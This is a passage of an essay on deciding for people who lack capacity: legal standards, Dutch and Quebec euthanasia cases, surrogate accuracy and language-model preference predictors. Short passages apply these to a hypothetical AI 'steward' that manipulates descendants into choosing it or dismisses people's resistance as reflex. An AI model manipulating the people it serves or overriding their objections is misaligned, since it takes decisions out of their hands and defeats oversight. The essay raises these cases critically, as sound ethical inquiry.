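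Even if the steward manipulated the descendants into choosing it, the charter does not become binding again, because they still would not have chosen what the founders wanted. The charter would still be useful as evidence of what people wanted before the steward influenced them, and if people now want something different, that is a reason to investigate how they came to change. The descendants would then need a fair chance to decide for themselves. They could run their own towns for ten years, with teachers and newspapers that the steward did not supervise, and then vote on whether to have it back. The steward should not design that trial, for the same reason that Ruth should not pick the assessor after sedating her father.

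## Best interests and the law on deciding for others

Doctors have to treat patients like Margo whether or not philosophers agree about them, so they need a rule for what a surrogate's decision should be based on. In medical ethics and American law the usual rule is an order of three standards, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the orthodox view:

1. If the patient left an advance directive that covers the situation, follow it.
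2. If she did not, use substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have decided if she had capacity.
3. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, or she never had capacity, decide by her best interests, meaning what would be good for her.

The order comes from ranking respect for a patient's choices above concern for her welfare. Doctors must accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment even if refusing harms her. If her choices are still owed that respect after she loses competence, her surrogate should look first for the choice she made and then for the choice she would have made. He should ask what is good for her only when he can find neither.

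American courts can demand strong evidence of what a patient would have chosen. A car crash in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan, a woman in Missouri, permanently unconscious, and her parents asked the hospital to remove her feeding tube. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that Missouri could insist on clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted the tube removed. Friends then recalled what she had said, a Missouri judge accepted their evidence, and she died that December after the tube was removed.

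The order suits permanently unconscious patients like Cruzan but suits people with dementia less well, partly because of legal limits on directives. *Decisionmaking at the End of Life* (Francis, 2001) points out that some American states let directives take effect only if the patient was terminally ill in a narrow sense or permanently comatose, and many people with dementia are neither. Yet in one study of patients with dementia, 53 per cent of those with pneumonia and 55 per cent of those with a broken hip died within six months.

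Francis would replace the strict order with a balance. The clearer the earlier choice, the more it should count, but a patient's very strong interests in her present experience should outweigh vaguer evidence of what she wanted. If Margo had only remarked at dinner that she never wanted to "end up like that", her enjoyment of her days would prevail. The balance helps less in the case Dworkin imagined, where Margo's directive is clear and her happiness is obvious.

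### The English checklist

English law does not use this order. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in her best interests. The Act leaves the phrase undefined because it has to cover so many kinds of decision. Instead, section 4 lists what the decision-maker has to do, including:

- consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when
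- encourage her to take part in the decision as fully as possible
- consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity
- consider the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had capacity
- consult her carers and others with an interest in her welfare, where this is practicable.

If the decision is about life-sustaining treatment, he must also not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death.

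An American surrogate would apply the patient's wishes and values as a separate standard, before best interests. English law makes them part of best interests, and its checklist does not rank past wishes above present ones. If Daniel disliked dogs all his life and now beams whenever the neighbour's spaniel comes in, Ruth has to consider both facts. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, although his wishes need not prevail.

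An adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance. If the refusal is valid and covers the situation, doctors must obey it without going through the best-interests checklist. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. An advance refusal fails if the person later does something clearly inconsistent with it, or if circumstances arise that they did not foresee and that would have changed their mind. Doctors do not have to obey a demand for treatment, but they must weigh it with everything else.

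Suppose Margo lived in England and had refused antibiotics in the proper form. Her doctors would probably have to leave her pneumonia untreated, however happy she was. If she had written the same words without a witness, the doctors would have to weigh her refusal against her present happiness, and would quite possibly treat her. It is uncomfortable that her treatment could depend on a witness's signature, though the formality does help doctors know whether a refusal binds them. The Act still leaves some room for argument, because it does not specify whether inconsistent conduct must come before the loss of capacity to invalidate a refusal.

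### One patient, three accounts of her good

Even a surrogate who cares only about what is good for the patient has to decide what that means. Elsie, an invented patient, is an 84-year-old former bus conductor with dementia who is about to leave hospital after breaking her hip. She cannot weigh up where to live, so her niece must choose between three places.

In the first care home, staff would keep Elsie warm, well fed and slightly drowsy in front of old musicals, and she would be content nearly all day. In her own flat she would be lonely and sometimes frightened, but she always said she wanted to stay there, and she still asks to. The second care home has physiotherapy every morning, a choir and a garden. There she would grumble about the bossy staff, but she would also walk again and make friends.

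If welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, the first home is best for her. If it consists of getting what she wants, she should go back to the flat. If some things, such as health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, the second home is probably best. Francis lists these hedonic, preference and objective accounts as ways to assess the interests of patients with dementia.

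Each account also has a drawback. The first implies that Elsie should be sedated more if that would make her happier still. The second works only while her old and new wishes agree. If she forgot the flat and began asking for her childhood home, which the council knocked down in 1961, her niece would have to choose between a wish Elsie no longer has and one nobody can satisfy. The third lets her niece override her for the sake of friends she says she doesn't want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that philosophers usually develop theories of welfare with fully capable adults in mind, so some theories need adjusting for people who can no longer enjoy, say, intellectual pleasures.

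Most relatives would mix the three accounts, perhaps by trying the flat with a carer every morning and a lift to the choir on Thursdays. That seems right, but it means two honest surrogates who agree on all the facts can still reach different decisions.

### Article 12 and supported decision-making

A United Nations treaty challenges the practice of deciding for other adults. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity, which differs from decision-making capacity, is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions with legal force, such as signing a lease. States must provide whatever support people need to use their legal capacity, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences".

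In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which the person makes the decision and others help her understand, reach and communicate it. If significant efforts fail to establish what she wants, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. Several governments disagree. Canada reserved the right to keep using substitute decision-makers, and the Netherlands declared that it would allow them as a last resort. Peru, by contrast, largely abolished guardianship for adults with disabilities in 2018.

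Much of this support is ordinary and inexpensive. Francis, writing before the treaty, recommends treating depression, correcting poor sight and hearing, and slowing conversations down, because many people with Alzheimer's disease cannot follow conversation at its usual pace. Francis also cites Lesley Fellows's suggestion that a patient who forgets her decision may well be competent to make it if she thinks the question through afresh each day and keeps reaching the same answer.

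But a supporter can also steer the person they are meant to help. Francis describes a New York case about a woman who refused a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe to help her breathe. The court considered whether her grandson had used undue influence, which is pressure from a trusted or dominant person that replaces another's free choice. It decided that he had only made his views known. Article 12 requires safeguards against undue influence, but private family conversations are hard to check.

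A deeper objection is that a person's will and preferences can conflict. A man with dementia may have always wanted to live long enough to see his granddaughter married, and still say so, yet refuse his heart tablets every morning because he thinks they are poison. To respect his will, a carer would have to find some way to get him to take the tablets, against his preference. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that "will" refers to a person's lasting values and commitments and "preferences" to what he wants at the moment, and that the will should normally have priority when they conflict. This is sensible, but it requires someone else to judge which of the man's wishes is the lasting one, which is close to substituted judgment.

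The phrase doesn't settle Margo's case either, because Dworkin would find her will in the directive, while Dresser would look at how she lives now. Supporters of Article 12 can reply that such cases are rare, and that courts have put many people under guardianship who only needed someone to explain things slowly. That is a good argument for trying support first, but a weaker one for abolishing substitute decision-makers altogether, since a woman in a coma cannot decide anything, however much help she has.

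### The Dutch coffee case

In the Netherlands, a doctor who ends a patient's life at her request commits a crime unless the doctor meets certain requirements. Among other things, the request must be voluntary and well considered, and the suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement. A written request can replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) recounts how courts applied these rules to a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia.

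Her mother had also had dementia and had spent years in a nursing home, which the daughter found traumatic. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still somewhat competent". In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right for such". She told her family doctor several times that she would want euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home. At home she often said she wanted to die, and always added "but not now".

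Once she was in a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician there to carry out the directive. When the geriatrician asked the woman if she wanted to die, she answered more than once that things were not that bad yet. One doctor who saw her found her cheerful, but she was often distressed and missed her husband. On 22 April 2016 the geriatrician put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman pulled back when the drip went in, then woke and tried to sit up during the lethal injection. Her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician finished.

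The review committee accepted that the woman's suffering was unbearable, but found her directive unclear and said the doctor should have stopped when the woman resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning. Prosecutors then charged the doctor with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder, although they asked the court not to punish her. It was the first prosecution of its kind since the euthanasia law took effect in 2002.

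The District Court of The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019. It reasoned that the woman's directive would have been pointless if she had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself. It also held that the doctor had no duty to ask a woman with such severe dementia whether she wanted to live or die, since this too would make directives useless. The second point goes too far, because a doctor can watch for a "no" without requiring the competent "yes" that would make the directive useless. The disciplinary board had objected on this point, because the doctor said she would have gone ahead even if her patient had said she did not want it.

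The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal on 21 April and quashed the disciplinary warning in a second ruling. It held that a written request must specifically ask for euthanasia if advanced dementia leaves the patient unable to express her will. Doctors may interpret such a request in the light of other evidence, and should consult two independent doctors instead of one. The patient's words or behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she described. But according to Buijsen, once she has lost the ability to form a will, what she says no longer automatically counts as withdrawing the request. The court also accepted that a doctor may have reason to sedate a patient beforehand if she might behave unpredictably.

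BMJ's *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (2020) adds that a doctor who breaks some of the requirements need not face a murder charge. Buijsen thinks the rulings gave doctors some certainty but were badly reasoned, because the court relied on old parliamentary papers and never mentioned the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Only 14 of the 947 deaths by euthanasia involving dementia that Dutch doctors reported from 2012 to 2019 were based on a written directive.

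Dutch law follows Dworkin only in part. Once a patient can no longer ask for euthanasia herself, the law requires a directive, but she must also be suffering unbearably. A doctor therefore could not lawfully kill Margo while she is content, whatever directive she had signed.

### Advance requests in Quebec

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical assistance in dying since October 2024. A person with an incurable illness that will take away her capacity describes the symptoms that should lead to her receiving that assistance. One Quebec woman with failing memory told Lethbridge News Now that her conditions include whether she can still remember her children.

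*Breaking down Bill C-41* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026) explains how the system tries to prevent staff from overlooking a request. The patient can name a trusted third person, who tells staff about the request and alerts them when the patient seems to be suffering as she described. Professionals caring for her must also check a registry once they learn that she has lost capacity. Staff must respect any sign of refusal or resistance, though a clinician may conclude that flinching from a needle is only a reflex. Under this rule, the geriatrician in The Hague would at least have had to stop and find out why her patient was sitting up.

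The Gentle Light's *Quebec's advance-request MAID program presents a complex example for other jurisdictions* puts the number of approved requests at more than 2,100. An approved request is not a death, and many of these people may never reach the conditions they set. (The province's total of 6,268 assisted deaths in the year to March 2025, in the Commission sur les soins de fin de vie's *Rapport annuel d’activités 2024-2025*, covers assisted deaths of every kind.)

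Canada's federal criminal law did not change when Quebec's law did. Quebec's prosecution service issued directives to deal with the conflict, but some doctors still held back for fear of prosecution, according to *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026) by AQDMD, the province's right-to-die association. On 27 October 2026 the federal government introduced a bill to remove the conflict. The bill would permit advance requests only in provinces and territories that pass their own laws on them, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026). Alberta has already ruled them out. Magennis and Carlson worry that doctors outside Quebec may never learn that a request exists, because the bill includes neither the trusted third person nor the duty to check the registry.

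Canada's bill on advance requests for medical assistance in dying would require the patient to be suffering intolerably when she receives it, even if every condition in her request has been met, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026). A woman who had forgotten her children but spent her days happily in the garden would not qualify. The Dutch also allow euthanasia on an advance request only if the patient is suffering at the time.

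### What each standard would ask of an AI steward

Legislators wrote these rules for individual patients, so applying them to an AI steward goes beyond their purpose. A steward that followed directives would have to obey recorded refusals, such as an instruction never to decide criminal trials. The English rules suggest that people should specify which decision the steward may not make and whether the refusal holds even if it leads to great harm. The refusal might also lapse in circumstances that nobody foresaw, but the steward should not judge whether it has.

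Under substituted judgment, the steward would have to work out what people would choose if they understood a problem as well as it did, and those people would struggle to check its answer. Under best interests, it would need a view about what makes a life go well. A mistaken view could do far more damage if held by the steward than by Elsie's niece, because a steward that cared only about pleasure could impose that view on a whole country.

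However, all three standards apply only to people who have lost capacity. For most adults, the steward could almost always support decisions rather than make them. It would explain a pension reform, for example, and voters would decide on it. Some decisions could not wait for voters, such as how to keep a failing power grid running overnight. Here the steward could follow the first item on the English checklist, which requires the decision-maker to consider whether the person will be able to decide later. It could keep the power on overnight and leave any lasting change to the grid until people had time to consider it.

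Support from a steward would also carry a greater risk of undue influence than support from a grandson. The woman in New York could listen to her doctors as well as her grandson, and a judge examined what he had said to her. If one system advised everybody about everything, people might have no second opinion. They should be able to choose their supporters, as patients in Quebec choose a trusted third person, and at least some of them should be independent of the steward.

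People who could not follow the steward's reasoning could still object to its actions. If many of them resisted, it should stop and let someone else find out why, because a steward that favored continuing would be inclined to dismiss their resistance as a reflex.

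## Substituted judgment: how well can anyone reconstruct another's wishes?

Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do cannot foresee every illness. A surrogate who follows the American order of standards therefore often has to start with substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a "counterfactual question" about what the patient would decide in these circumstances if he had capacity, and a moral claim that others should follow that decision. Dworkin and his critics argued mostly about the moral claim. The counterfactual question is also a problem because it is ambiguous and surrogates often answer it incorrectly.

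### Which Daniel should Ruth ask?

Imagine that Daniel's pacemaker battery will soon run out and he can't follow the cardiologist's explanation of the operation to replace it. At seventy-five he told Ruth that he would not want doctors to keep him alive once he could no longer read. He can't read now, but he enjoys the radio and his brother's visits.

Ruth could imagine going back to Daniel at seventy-five and describing his present life to him. He would probably refuse the new battery. Or she could imagine the present Daniel thinking clearly for an hour, remembering last week's visit and knowing that he will soon be confused again. He might well accept the battery.

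New Jersey's Supreme Court imagined a lucid interval of this kind in 1976, in the case of Karen Quinlan, a permanently unconscious young woman on a ventilator. It hardly mattered whether the judges pictured her before her collapse or briefly awake after it, because she had experienced nothing in between that could have changed her mind. Daniel has had several years of dementia and has enjoyed much of them, which could have changed his.

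The lucid hour is also harder to imagine than it seems, because Ruth has to decide what returns along with Daniel's ability to reason. If his old pride in his reading returns, he will probably judge as he did at seventy-five. If he keeps his present tastes and regains only the ability to reason, he will judge more like Carter's imagined Margo, who is content with her life and disowns her directive. No fact about Daniel determines which version is right, so Ruth would be making a moral choice, even if she felt she was working out what her father was like.

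Researchers describe the wishes a surrogate should follow in two ways. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that surrogates should choose as patients would "if they were currently able to do so". In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), much the same team refers to the values patients held "when last autonomous". A BMJ blog post describes a working group that tried to build software to predict patients' wishes about resuscitation and had to ask whether the software should predict the instruction a patient had on file or the one he would have wanted.

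### How often surrogates are right

The best-known evidence on surrogates' accuracy is *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a systematic review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses to the patients, such as a stroke that left them in a coma and on a ventilator, and asked which treatments they would want. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Accuracy was no higher among surrogates chosen by the patient than among next of kin, or among pairs who had already discussed the patient's wishes.

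These studies compare a surrogate's prediction with what a competent person says she would want if she had an illness she doesn't have. They can test whether Ruth could predict Daniel's wishes at seventy-five, but not his wishes in a lucid hour. They may also overestimate how accurate surrogates are, because surrogates in a real emergency are frightened and short of sleep.

Later research on dementia gives similar figures. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles, most of which measured surrogates' accuracy. Median accuracy was 71 per cent, and the middle half of the results fell between 64 and 75 per cent.

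The evidence on talking beforehand is more mixed than the 2006 review suggests. In one study of 300 pairs that Clayton and colleagues include, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care. A study of 2,750 pairs found no such benefit. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, notes that discussion seems mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. That helps little if they confidently give a wrong answer instead.

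Randomised trials are more informative, because families who choose to discuss death may differ from those who avoid it. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022), doctors in Portugal went through patients' directives with the patients and their carers. Agreement between patients and carers improved on 8 of 12 questions, compared with 3 of 12 in the control group, but with only 58 pairs the differences were not statistically significant.

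A larger trial did find an effect. Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, enrolled 426 pairs of patients and surrogates at American dialysis clinics. Staff at some clinics led a structured conversation that typically lasted an hour. Two weeks later, 61.0 per cent of those pairs gave matching answers in both scenarios, compared with 50.3 per cent of pairs given usual care. Both members of each pair answered again after the conversation, so some patients may have moved towards their surrogate's view.

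Surrogates may also predict wrongly because they cannot picture the illness. Clayton and colleagues describe a small experiment with 14 pairs in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others only heard a description. Everyone who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others.

### Why 68 per cent may mean very little

A surrogate can be right some of the time just by guessing the most common answer. Being right 68 per cent of the time therefore suggests she is well informed only if fewer than 68 per cent of patients would have given that answer.

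Take 100 imaginary patients, of whom 70 would refuse resuscitation and 30 would want it. Someone who knew nothing about any of them could guess "refuse" every time and be right about 70. Surrogates who were right 68 per cent of the time would do slightly worse. Their answers might look like this:

| | Right about the 70 who refuse | Right about the 30 who want it | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
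| Always guess "refuse" | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Surrogates | 50 | 18 | 68 |

But these surrogates do know something, since they recognise 18 of the 30 patients who want resuscitation, and the blind guess misses all of them. A statistic called kappa measures how much better they do than luck. The surrogates predict refusal for 62 patients, correctly for 50 and wrongly for 12. If they assigned those 62 refusals at random, they would be right for about 55 of the 100 patients on average. Kappa is the improvement on luck divided by the largest possible improvement, or (68 − 55) ÷ (100 − 55), which is about 0.29. Perfect prediction would score 1, and the blind guess scores 0. If the patients were evenly divided, the same 68 per cent would be well above the 50 per cent that a blind guess could reach.

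This happens with real patients too. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a hypothetical stroke. Surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. However, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it, and kappa was 0.18.

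The team behind the 2006 review made a similar comparison in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They used a crude rule drawn from opinion research. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that he will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that he does not. The rule uses no information about the patient except his prognosis. In the scenarios it could cover, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time. (Both scores are above 68 per cent probably because these scenarios were easier.)

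Total accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Resuscitating a man who would have refused may give him some bad weeks, while failing to resuscitate a man who wanted it ends his life. A surrogate who is unsure therefore has some reason to lean towards treatment, at least if it can be stopped later.

### Patient preference predictors

If a crude rule can match families, a better one might beat them. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014, as Funer and Hempeler (2026) recount in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. It would work as follows:

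1. Researchers survey a large sample of people about their age, religion, education and other characteristics, and ask which treatments they would want in various illnesses.
2. A statistical model finds which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. When a patient loses capacity, his doctor enters his characteristics and his condition.
4. The model estimates how likely he is to want each treatment.
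5. His surrogate and doctors consider the estimate when they decide.

Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of his demographic groups. A devout, highly educated widower of eighty may not want what most such widowers want, and even if he does, his reasons are his own. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4, which would use a language model:

1. With the patient's permission if possible, or otherwise his surrogate's, developers collect material by or about him. This could include emails, medical records, answers to questionnaires and choices in games designed to reveal his values.
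2. They fine-tune a language model on this material, which means giving an already trained model further training on a narrower set of texts. They can make it go through the medical texts more often so that these count for more.
3. Doctors describe the patient's situation, and the model predicts what he would choose, how strongly he would feel about it and how he would want others to make the decision.
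4. His surrogate and doctors weigh the prediction with everything else they know.

Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey-based predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, but a P4 might predict from her own writing that she, unusually, would want it to continue.

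### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first predictor to use machine learning. They used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland from a survey on ageing to train one model on demographic facts, another on facts likely to be in medical records and a third on richer personal information. All three predicted whether participants would want resuscitation more accurately than the participants' own partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. The result is useful, although the stroke study shows that a method can beat relatives without knowing anything about the individual.

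A small study in Singapore came closer to the P4. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to decide about resuscitation for them. Participants and agent agreed 86.7 per cent of the time across five scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The participants had told the agent their preferences during the same session, so it did not have to infer them from old emails. Some of the scenarios may also have been easy, since most people would want resuscitation if they were likely to recover.

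A less encouraging result comes from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tested whether language models could learn a person's moral preferences from 20 of their decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Including these decisions in the prompt made the models little or no better at predicting the person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same decisions predicted 82 per cent of those other choices, so the decisions contained enough information and the language models failed to use it. Fine-tuning might work better than prompting, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Choosing who gets a kidney also differs from choosing one's own treatment.

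None of these tests could compare a prediction with what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Earp and colleagues admit in their 2026 paper that the patient cannot confirm the prediction, and that the illness may have changed even a patient who recovers.

### Is a prediction any substitute for consent?

If your neighbour is certain you would lend her your car, she still has to ask. Consent is an act, and even an accurate prediction that someone would consent is only evidence about that person. Neither Ruth nor a patient preference predictor can give Daniel's consent by guessing it, so a prediction from either should carry less authority than a directive, and this argument doesn't favour her guess over the software's. Daniel refused a feeding tube, and his doctors should not set that refusal aside because a model estimates an 80 per cent chance that he would have changed his mind.

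People also care about who decides. A patient may want his wife to make the decision even if she is likely to get it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that patients could say in advance whether they want a P4, and cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often surrogates are mistaken. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests.

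Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox had objected, before they published the Swiss predictor, that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that a family can respect a grandfather's refusal of treatment without knowing exactly why he refused. That is true if he foresaw his present situation. If he did not, his reasons help show whether the refusal still applies, which is why Carter wanted directives to include them.

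A record of past choices may also misrepresent someone who has since changed. A woman who mocked religion online at thirty may have joined a church at sixty and never written about it. Earp and colleagues reply that patients could exclude old posts, and that relatives rely on "static memories" too. But Ruth sees her father every day, and can notice that he has come to love the radio. Dementia also makes people write less, so most of a patient's record will date from before the illness. A P4 trained on it would tend to predict what Daniel wanted at seventy-five, even if nobody had decided that his wishes at that age should guide his care. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development in Singapore that is meant to learn how a person's priorities shift between situations. This would help if people used it regularly while they still had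 capacity.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma that a woman's emails can illustrate. If they record what she wanted, her family can read them, and if they don't, the model may have little to go on. But a model might find a pattern across ten thousand emails that no relative would have time to read. Still, it would be better to settle the matter while she can answer for herself. Funer and Hempeler want more investment in digital tools that help people plan their care and write directives. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct and approve. The woman could then reject anything that no longer matched her wishes, and the directive would be her own decision.

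### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky asked a similar question about everyone at once. He wanted a goal for the first extremely powerful AI and did not trust its programmers, himself included, to write down the right values. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agreed with one another.

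In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would give him box B. Ruth might reason the same way if her father had once refused an operation only because he thought he would have to sell his house to pay for it. Coherent extrapolated volition and substituted judgment both try to serve a person's own values instead of the decider's, and both require guessing what the person would have chosen.

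However, a surrogate using substituted judgment decides as the patient would have with only the ordinary capacity he used to have, including his mistakes. If a Jehovah's Witness is unconscious after a crash, his surrogate should refuse a blood transfusion because he would have refused it. Yudkowsky asks what the patient would want if he knew more. If no god forbids transfusions, a sufficiently informed version of the patient would know that and might accept the blood. Competent people are free to make decisions about their own lives based on false beliefs, and correcting every such belief before consulting them would take that freedom away.

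A defender could reply that Yudkowsky meant to give an AI its starting goal, not to have it overrule individual patients. Wiser versions of ourselves would probably want everyone to stay free to make mistakes, but that freedom would then depend on a prediction even harder to check than Ruth's. She knew her father for decades while he had capacity, and researchers can test surrogates by questioning people who still have it, but nobody has met a humanity that knows far more and thinks far faster. Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem. He used "distance" to describe how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from, and he considered having someone inspect the predicted outcome and veto it if it looked terrible.

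The other large difference is that a surrogate speaks for one patient. Ruth may ask her uncle what Daniel would want, but she does not count her uncle's own wishes. An AI that extrapolated humanity's wishes would have to combine those of billions of people. Yudkowsky proposed that it act only where those wishes largely cohered, and that it need less agreement to hold back than to act. This might let it stop an asteroid, but it would help less with abortion or the treatment of farm animals, unless those disagreements come mostly from ignorance. Some disagreements do, but two sisters can accept every fact about their mother's stroke and still differ over whether to keep her alive.

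The answer would also depend on choices about the method. People who learned the same facts in a different order might end up wanting different things. Someone would also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, which for the self-government charter means choosing the founders, their descendants, or both.

An AI steward could usually just ask people what they want. Nobody designed preference predictors for governing, but a steward might use something like them to draft proposals that people were likely to accept. If it predicted that 95 per cent of a town would approve a site for a new hospital, it should still hold a vote. The other 5 per cent might know that the site floods, and their neighbours might change their minds once they heard.

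## The disability paradox: how outsiders misjudge diminished lives

If a surrogate cannot work out what a patient would have chosen, she has to ask whether his life is still good for him. Ruth faces this question whenever she finds Daniel by the radio with a book he can no longer read. Healthy people tend to answer it too pessimistically. The disability paradox is that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, although outsiders expect a poor one.

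### What disabled people report

The usual reference for the paradox is Albrecht and Devlieger's *The disability paradox* (1999). They interviewed 153 disabled people on set topics, letting them answer in their own words. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent. Both good and poor ratings seemed to depend on finding a balance between body, mind and spirit and on getting along with the people around them. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, those who gave good ratings tended to focus on abilities they had kept and new ways of coping, while those who gave poor ones often mentioned pain and fatigue.

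Nearly half the group did not rate their lives as good, so the result is surprising only if outsiders would have expected far fewer good ratings. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a fact sheet from the campaign group Not Dead Yet, reports a 1994 study of spinal injuries in which 86 per cent of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought their own quality of life would be average or better with the same injury. The staff were predicting a life they had never lived, which was Dresser's worry about people who write directives.

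Locked-in syndrome, a more extreme case, leaves a person fully conscious but unable to speak or to move much more than the eyes, usually after a brainstem stroke. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied (54 per cent), and 65 of them answered enough questions to be included. They rated their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they fell ill. Forty-seven rated it zero or above, with a median of +3, and the other 18 had a median of −4. Only 21 per cent of the group spent most of the day on activities they considered important, so many of the happy patients did not.

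Happier patients may have been more likely to reply, and those who skipped the key questions had more pain and less education. But even if all 103 patients whose answers are missing were unhappy, 47 of the 168, or 28 per cent, would still be happy. Dependence on helpers is harder to correct for, because a man who answers by blinking while his wife writes down the letters may not want to tell her that he is miserable.

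Only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and Bruno and colleagues say this makes their happiness harder to interpret. The two answers may be consistent, since someone can enjoy her life and still not want to risk waking up with further brain damage. Four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

### How wrong are the outsiders?

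In *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021), Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues asked American doctors how the quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of people without disability. Of the 714 doctors who completed the survey (a response rate of 61 per cent), 82.4 per cent answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse".

The figure does not prove that the doctors were mistaken, though many disability advocates would call their view prejudice. It combines doctors who thought disabled people were slightly worse off with those who thought they were much worse off, and the first group may have been right about the average. Hiller (2023) reviewed the research in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* and concluded that disabled people have lower well-being on average, that prejudice and poor access probably do not explain the whole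 difference, but that most disabled people in wealthy countries live good lives. In a large survey from 1990, for example, over two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied with their lives, but disabled people were more than four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied.

Hiller also corrects the popular claim that people paralysed in accidents soon become as happy as they were before. In the study usually cited for it, by Philip Brickman and colleagues in 1978, 29 accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5 and remembered their earlier happiness as 4.41, though they were less unhappy than the researchers had expected.

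Studies that follow the same people for years are more informative. Richard Lucas used a German survey in which people rated their life satisfaction before and after becoming disabled. Satisfaction fell sharply among those with moderate or severe disabilities and had not recovered five years later, even after he adjusted for lost work and income. Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez used the same survey and found no statistically significant lasting loss, so the size of the effect depends partly on the method. Nattavudh Powdthavee found that people who had been seriously disabled for four years or more had an average life satisfaction of 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint.

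So outsiders are often right that a disability makes life worse, but they exaggerate how much. This can affect treatment. Iezzoni and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that some doctors assume disabled women with early breast cancer care little about how their bodies look and so would prefer to have the whole breast removed.

### When carers rate a life with dementia

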